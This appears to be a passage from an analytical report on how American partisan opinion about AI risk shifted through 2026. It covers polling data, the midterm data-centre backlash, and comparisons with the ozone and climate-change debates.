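Trump's own message then became less clear. On 19 September he again called the campaign against AI a hoax, but he also promised an AI czar and an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told reporters that the companies would "self-police" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A Republican who followed this could conclude either that the danger was invented or that it was real enough to need some controls.

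### Republicans used to be more worried

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) is the best record of how each party's views have changed. It gives the share of each party who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the table, a negative gap means Republicans were more concerned.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap in points | All adults |
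|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 | 37% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 | 52% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 | 51% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 | 52% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. We would expect similar increases if both parties were reacting to ChatGPT or to the same expert warnings. By 2026, concern had risen another 10 points among Democrats and fallen 10 among Republicans. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, although the gap between the parties had shifted by 20 points.

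The partisan gap in expectations about jobs also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

Pew conducted its 2026 interviews in June, so Trump's September posts cannot have caused the reversal, but earlier cues might have. His administration had long opposed AI regulation, and some Democrats may have become warier of an industry they associated with him. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties were equally concerned in 2025 but already differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI.

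The change since 2023 came mostly from the most ideological members of each party. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. This fits the cue account if strongly ideological people follow politics more closely. But liberals and conservatives also have different values, which may have become more relevant as people began to argue about data centres and regulation.

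Fear of extinction, by contrast, rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about this went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Republican leaders therefore do not seem to have talked conservatives out of this fear. With only two measurements three years apart, we cannot tell when liberals became more worried.

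### Why the September polls do not show a trend

Several polls published in the weeks around Trump's posts give results by party. Blaze News (2026) reports the Politico results by how people voted in 2024, so "Democrats" and "Republicans" in the two Politico rows mean supporters of each side in that election. The other results come from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), two YouGov polls, including *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Universities, news organisations and polling companies ran these polls, not campaign groups.

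| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | Development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
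| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Changing the question can change the gap a lot, even when opinion stays the same. In the two Politico rows, the same people answered both questions on the same days, yet the gap was zero on one and 14 points on the other. The increase in the last column from one point to 25 in about ten weeks therefore doesn't show that the gap grew over that time.

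The two figures also measure different levels of concern. The Wisconsin figure, about 85% in both parties, includes people who see AI as only somewhat risky, while the Economist figure covers only people who consider the risks very serious. The parties could therefore agree almost completely that AI is risky and still differ greatly in how many of their supporters are seriously alarmed.

The YouGov poll in July and the AP-NORC poll in late September are the closest we have to a comparison of opinion before and after Trump's posts. Both included similar questions about the pace of AI development, and their national results were almost identical, at 63% and 64%. But the gap between the parties was about twice as large in September. We would expect this pattern if Trump's posts had made Democrats more worried and Republicans less so.

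The apparent fall among Republicans, from 56% to about half, is small enough that it may come from differences between the two polls. About 11% of people in the YouGov poll did not choose any of the three speeds, compared with about 1% in the AP-NORC poll. The pollsters also used different samples, and the AP-NORC figures by party are only approximate.

Results by party from a question that the same pollster asked before and after 14 September would be much better evidence, but no pollster appears to have published them. Quinnipiac's repeated question produced a steady national result, but that does not show whether the parties moved in opposite directions. A CBS News poll conducted from 16 to 18 September found that opinions on AI did not closely follow party.

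Democrats and Republicans still agree on some remedies. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans, including most supporters of both parties, thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an October poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more government regulation of AI. Despite the 21-point gap, most of the Republicans polled disagreed with Trump on regulation.

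Neither party is widely trusted on AI. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Trump's cues may therefore persuade fewer Republicans on AI than on issues where they trust the party more.

### Is AI where climate change was in the late 1990s?

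The Kyoto debate of 1997 is the closest parallel, because national leaders had begun to disagree openly about a warning from scientists. The debate divided strong partisans within months, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans still gave similar answers in 1998. By this comparison, AI is already more divisive than climate change was in 1998. Pew found a seven-point gap among ordinary partisans before Trump's posts, and most of the gaps in the September polls were larger.

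The partisan gap on AI has shifted at a similar speed to the gap on climate change, about four points a year. On Pew's question about AI, the difference between Democrats and Republicans shifted by 21 points in five years, from −14 to 7. On Gallup's question about whether warming had begun, it shifted by 36 points in the ten years after 1998. The comparison is rough because one question measures concern and the other belief, and the AI gap may not continue to grow.

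A gap of the same size also meant more in the 1990s, because Democrats and Republicans now disagree about far more subjects. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* (Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 2025) compared concern about AI's effect on the environment with concern about other polluting industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. A survey by Clearer Thinking in October 2025 found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI.

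Republican leaders have also responded to AI differently than they did to global warming. In 1997 they argued mainly with a Democratic administration, but in 2026 they argued with one another, and some of the most prominent warnings came from business leaders. Republican voters could take AI risk seriously without siding with a Democrat, which was harder for those who heard about global warming mainly from Al Gore.

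### What happened in the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and many of them had campaigned against data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

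AI mattered to many voters, but other issues mattered more. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

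Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear of AI itself, because people can object to a data centre's noise or water use without thinking that AI will escape human control. When the survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views on data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

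In the same survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. People who opposed them were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, but some people may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates they already supported opposed them.

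CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll did not want a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This resembles Lenz's finding that voters give little weight to single issues when they choose between parties.

The AI industry's money did not divide neatly by party. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes two rival groups. Public First (not the firm of the same name behind Politico's poll) wants stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

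| Group | Spending on the midterms | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |

The success rates are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found in election filings that the group's spending helped both Democrats and Republicans. Public First also supported members of both parties. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after objections from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

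Some Republican leaders followed public opinion instead of Trump. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had predicted in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost the election to a Democrat who said the pause existed "in name only". Republicans lost heavily across the state, so his defeat does not show that voters punished him for changing sides.

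### What would show that voters are following their leaders?

The cue account predicts that Republican concern will drop below the 49% that Pew recorded in June 2026 over the coming year if Trump keeps calling AI risk a hoax and his critics in the party fall silent. The drop should be largest among Republicans who follow politics closely. If Republican leaders continue to disagree with one another, Republican voters should remain divided, and any growth in the gap between the parties should come mostly from Democrats.

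Backlash could widen the gap even if Trump says nothing more. Democrats in Congress plan to use their new majority against the industry, and Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. If Democratic politicians become more prominent in the news and AI regulation becomes known as a Democratic cause, some Republicans who now favour it may turn against it for that reason. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans reacted this way on climate change.

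Other results would count against the cue account. If concern rose equally in both parties after a serious AI accident, while Trump continued to deny the danger, that would suggest people were responding to the accident. The gap between the parties might also grow mainly among people who pay little attention to politics, who are the least likely to have heard what party leaders say. For example, if concern fell from 49% to 38% among inattentive Republicans by 2027, but only from 49% to 48% among attentive ones, Trump's posts would be an unlikely explanation.

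To test these predictions, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions more than once, and report the answers by both party and how closely people follow politics.

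## What carries over from ozone and climate to AI?

AI resembles the ozone problem in one useful way, because only a few companies make the most advanced systems. In most other respects it is closer to climate change, since restraint may be expensive and rival countries distrust one another. AI may also leave less time to act than either problem, though experts disagree about that.

| | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Advanced AI |
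|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production | Every country emits greenhouse gases | A few companies, mainly in the US and China |
| Substitutes | Easy to find for most sprays, harder for refrigeration | Solar power and electric cars are now widely available | No proven way to control much more capable systems |
| Cost of restraint | Low: about $21 billion for the US under the Montreal Protocol | High: about $325 billion for the US under Kyoto | Unknown, and highest for companies and investors |
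| Who suffers, and when | People who get skin cancer, mostly decades later | People worldwide, already and increasingly | Some users and workers now, possibly everyone later |
| Visibility of damage | People could not see it, but instruments could measure it | People notice heatwaves but not what causes them | People see scams and cyberattacks, but may not see a loss of control coming |
| Rivalry between states | Commercial, mainly between the US and Europe | Economic, over which countries must cut emissions | Commercial and military, mainly between the US and China |
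| Time available | 13 years passed between the first warning and the treaty | Decades, with damage growing throughout | Anything from a few years to many decades |

### Who would have to give something up?

Governments could control CFCs partly because few companies made them. This advantage may not last with AI. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reports that Chinese start-ups have already produced competitive models. Trained AI models are also easier to hide and move than chemical plants, because they are files that people can copy. An agreement between producers would therefore be easier to reach and enforce now than after many more companies have caught up.

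Finding substitutes is a bigger problem for AI than for climate change. Harlan's Arabic-language article *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* points out that solar power and electric cars are proven ways to cut emissions, while nobody yet has a way to prevent a loss of control over AI.

If companies stopped developing more powerful AI systems, most people would not need a substitute, because they could keep the chatbots they already use. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), considers the risk from present models low and worries about far more capable successors. Ordinary users would lose only future improvements in a pause, whereas a carbon tax raises their bills immediately. Public support for slowing AI may therefore last better than support for climate taxes has. However, the lost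 improvements could include new medicines, and pollsters rarely ask people to weigh those against the risk.

Visible damage seems to affect public concern less than one might expect. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy whom Harlan quotes, argues that climate change is the more concrete threat because it is already killing people, as in that summer's European heatwaves. Yet researchers have found no consistent effect of extreme weather on Americans' concern about climate change, and Americans gave up CFC sprays before anyone had measured damage. A serious AI accident might alarm people, but these cases give little reason to expect that it would.

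Rivalry between states is harder to judge. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how rivals would react. If American and Chinese companies each had an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk would be 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the Americans stopped and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 5%, so acting alone would be worthwhile. But if the Chinese companies then took the lead and became careless, raising their own risk to 10%, the combined risk would be slightly higher than before.

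China may also doubt American motives. Robson's *Artificial insinuations* quotes the journalist Robinson Meyer, who argues that American politicians will have to persuade China that their proposals are not a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. Some Europeans had similar suspicions about American proposals on CFCs and signed the treaty anyway, but they did not see the United States as a military rival.

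### What if there are only a few years?

Worry about climate change did not settle at a higher level until 28 years after Gallup's first poll on the subject. Worry about AI has grown much faster, rising 14 points in eight months on Pew's measure. If time is short, slow lawmaking is therefore a bigger obstacle than the time public opinion takes to change.

Even the ozone timetable could be too slow for AI. Molina and Rowland published their warning in June 1974. The American spray-can ban began four years and four months later, governments signed the treaty after 13 years, and they had until 1998 to halve their use of CFCs. Starting from the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, the same intervals would bring a first national ban in September 2027, a treaty in August 2036 and a 50% cut in 2047. Jacob Coxon fears that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The starting point is arbitrary, since people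 had warned about AI long before 2023, but an earlier one would make the response to AI look slower.

Late action is also worth less if the damage is sudden and permanent. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences calculated that waiting two more years to halve CFC use would make almost no difference to the ozone layer. Late action on climate change still helps. Harlan reports that scientists once thought the world might warm by 4°C above pre-industrial levels, but now expect 2.6°C on current policies and trends. But a law passed after people had permanently lost control of an AI system would achieve nothing.

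A catastrophe might not be sudden, however. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that people could automate one process after another until everything was automated and then something went wrong. That would give governments more chances to notice the danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the whole idea of a superintelligent machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. If they are right, governments can correct mistakes as they go, and rules written in a hurry could do more harm than good.

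A short deadline would also make a partisan split more damaging. On climate change, the gap between Democrats and Republicans opened within about ten years and has not closed. If a similar gap opened on AI, it might not close before the deadline.

People who attach short deadlines to their warnings risk being trusted less next time if nothing happens. Coxon said only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so he would not be wrong if it didn't, but many people may forget that qualification.

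Hopkins (2026) argues in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* that the real difference between climate change and AI is time. He also calls climate change a failure of will, which responds to pressure, and AI a failure of knowledge, which does not. He is right that public pressure cannot produce a way to control an advanced system. But it could lead governments to slow development while researchers look for one, and slowing development requires will more than knowledge.

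### Are AI companies like Exxon?

Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (Meyer, 2026) opens by describing an enormous company whose researcher becomes convinced that its products threaten humanity. The company is Exxon, though many readers would have guessed Anthropic. By the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists had concluded that burning more fossil fuels would warm the planet, with "potentially catastrophic" effects. One senior scientist warned that hard choices about energy might become critical within five to ten years. According to *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023), the scientists' forecasts were remarkably accurate, although the company's public statements contradicted them.

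The comparison is weakest on what the companies told the public. Geoffrey Supran, who researches the oil industry's history, testified to the Senate Budget Committee that the fossil fuel industry stayed silent for as long as it could, until James Hansen's testimony made climate change front-page news in 1988. By contrast, the heads of AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, and some called for a slower pace in 2026.

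But the AI companies have kept building, as Exxon kept selling oil. In a post quoted by TheWrap, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, attributed this to developers' commercial incentives and their belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to go public within a year. They also fear that an agreement to slow down together could break competition law. A law that bound every American company would solve that problem, though it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

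DuPont is a closer match for AI companies than Exxon is. It came to support international limits on CFCs while it was still making them, and Sam Altman has similarly told OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down alongside other laboratories. But DuPont hoped to sell substitutes, whereas AI companies would be restricting their main product while asking investors to buy their shares.

The AI companies' openness may not last, either. In Meyer's account, Exxon first led a large research effort that confirmed the science, and turned against it only in the late 1980s, when politicians began to take an interest. AI companies will face a similar test if Congress comes close to passing strict rules. Some in the industry, including OpenAI's president, are already funding opposition to such rules.

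Robson, a climate sceptic, considers the Exxon story a conspiracy theory. He argues that nobody can have hidden climate change when scientists, politicians and journalists have talked about it constantly for 30 years. But Meyer accuses Exxon of convincing people that the science was unsettled, which it could do without keeping the subject secret. Robson also doubts that the campaign achieved much, and this argument is stronger because climate deniers appeared in only a minority of mainstream news stories.

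### Is AI risk another false alarm?

Some critics on the right see warnings about AI as a repeat of warnings about climate change. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* describes a pattern in which people predict imminent catastrophe and demand sweeping government action, but the catastrophe doesn't arrive on schedule. A column in The Spectator Australia, *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), calls Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns about AI, the technology's Al Gore.

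CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and adds older examples. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s other writers said the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

A list of failed warnings proves little, because it leaves out the correct ones, such as the warnings that smoking causes cancer and that CFCs destroy ozone. Climate change does not belong on the list, since even Exxon's scientists forecast the warming accurately, although some people exaggerated its consequences. A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the worst. And a mistaken prediction of famine in 1964 has no bearing on whether engineers can control an AI system.

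The conservative writer Oren Cass compares climate and AI more carefully. Welborn (2026), in *How to Worry About AI*, reposts the opening of an essay in which Cass says that neither risk is a hoax but that people exaggerate both. Cass's earlier *Surely Climate Catastrophists Have a Better Argument Than This* praised the IPCC's summary of the science and assumed 3 to 4°C of warming this century, but denied that this threatened civilisation. He objects to weak causal chains between a real problem and a predicted collapse.

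Predictions of AI catastrophe are open to the same objection. Harlan notes that even the boldest predictions often leave out how humanity would die. If a scenario needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance given that the previous ones have happened, its overall chance is only about 3%. But there may be many routes to disaster, and ruling out one does little to rule out the others. Cass admits that his habit of rejecting catastrophe would serve him badly if one were imminent. His preference for muddling through also works best when early damage is small enough for people to learn from.

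Whatever its merits, comparing AI to climate change may give many Republicans a reason to dismiss concerns about AI, because most Republicans do not accept that humans are the main cause of warming. President Trump has used the comparison to dismiss such concerns. People who want both parties to take AI seriously may do better to avoid the comparison.

### Can advocates prevent a partisan split?

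Some people who work on AI safety have drawn lessons from Guber's polls, which show the parties moving apart on climate as the evidence grew stronger. They think people reason towards whatever their friends believe, and that forceful arguments make this worse. So they advise one another to be patient and respectful, to avoid overstating their certainty, and to reach the public before its views on AI harden along party lines.

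This is sensible advice, but the climate evidence suggests that who delivers a message matters more than how they deliver it. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical, and there is no evidence that a politer tone would have helped. Conservatives who take AI risk seriously may persuade other conservatives more effectively than any scientist can.

In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor at the magazine argues that AI agents are behaving unreliably and threatening the digital systems everyone depends on. The editor nonetheless presents agreeing with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein as an embarrassing confession, and describes a growing consensus on the right that such fears are foolish. The editor also argues that the attack on Hugging Face should have alerted people to the danger but instead made it harder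 to deal with, which would suggest that a frightening event can divide people as well as unite them.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children instead?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners, argues that warnings about extinction do not mobilise people. It suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for them on AI.

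A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

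The method ranks the 18 messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade. One would come first even if none of them worked. Focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the top-ranked message, because people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The ozone case supports the basic idea, since a theory about atmospheric chemistry reached Americans as a story about hair spray and skin cancer. But Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that action on everyday harms will help prevent a catastrophe. In their main example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots leads to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would then apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that politicians might stop at something like age limits.

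Similarly, the American ban on CFCs covered most sprays but not refrigerators. The ban helped bring about wider controls, but only nine years later.

Another difficulty in comparing AI with climate change is that AI's present and future risks may be less closely related. In an older debate, the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to deal with the harm AI does now and stop worrying about superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* replied that nobody would dismiss a future famine because climate change is already causing wildfires. A reader objected, in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, that future climate damage is just more of the present kind, whereas today's AI may never lead to superintelligence.

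Acemoglu's critic is right that present harms do not disprove future ones, but the reader's distinction between climate and AI matters for campaigners. Cutting emissions now reduces both present and future damage, while an age limit on chatbots would not help make a more advanced system controllable. So whether a campaign about AI's everyday harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on which laws it wins.

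### Does policy need public opinion?

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that democratic governments respond to public opinion, but mainly on issues that people consider important. When an issue matters less to people, officials, lobbyists and institutions have more influence. In their own June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

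Governments have sometimes acted with little public pressure, as they did on the ozone treaty. They have also ignored public opinion when few people felt strongly enough to punish them for it, as American regulators did when they let GM crops spread.

Public opinion had a more direct effect on data centres. Voters could see what companies were building near them and could often vote on a ballot measure to limit it. Even the governor of Texas gave way to public opinion.

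Nothing comparable has happened in federal law on advanced AI. Most supporters of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 was voluntary, and Senator Hawley's proposed programme to evaluate advanced AI was still a bill.

More agreement is unlikely to close this gap, because most Americans already wanted AI carefully managed in 2018. Saying so in a survey takes little effort, and few people have done more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Politicians who oppose regulation can therefore ignore the polls at little risk, particularly when industry groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

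Public opinion could influence politicians before a mass movement forms if they anticipate how voters will react, as Kennedy did over Vietnam. This gives a senator a reason to support AI regulation now only if the senator expects a serious AI accident before the next election and thinks voters would blame politicians rather than the companies.
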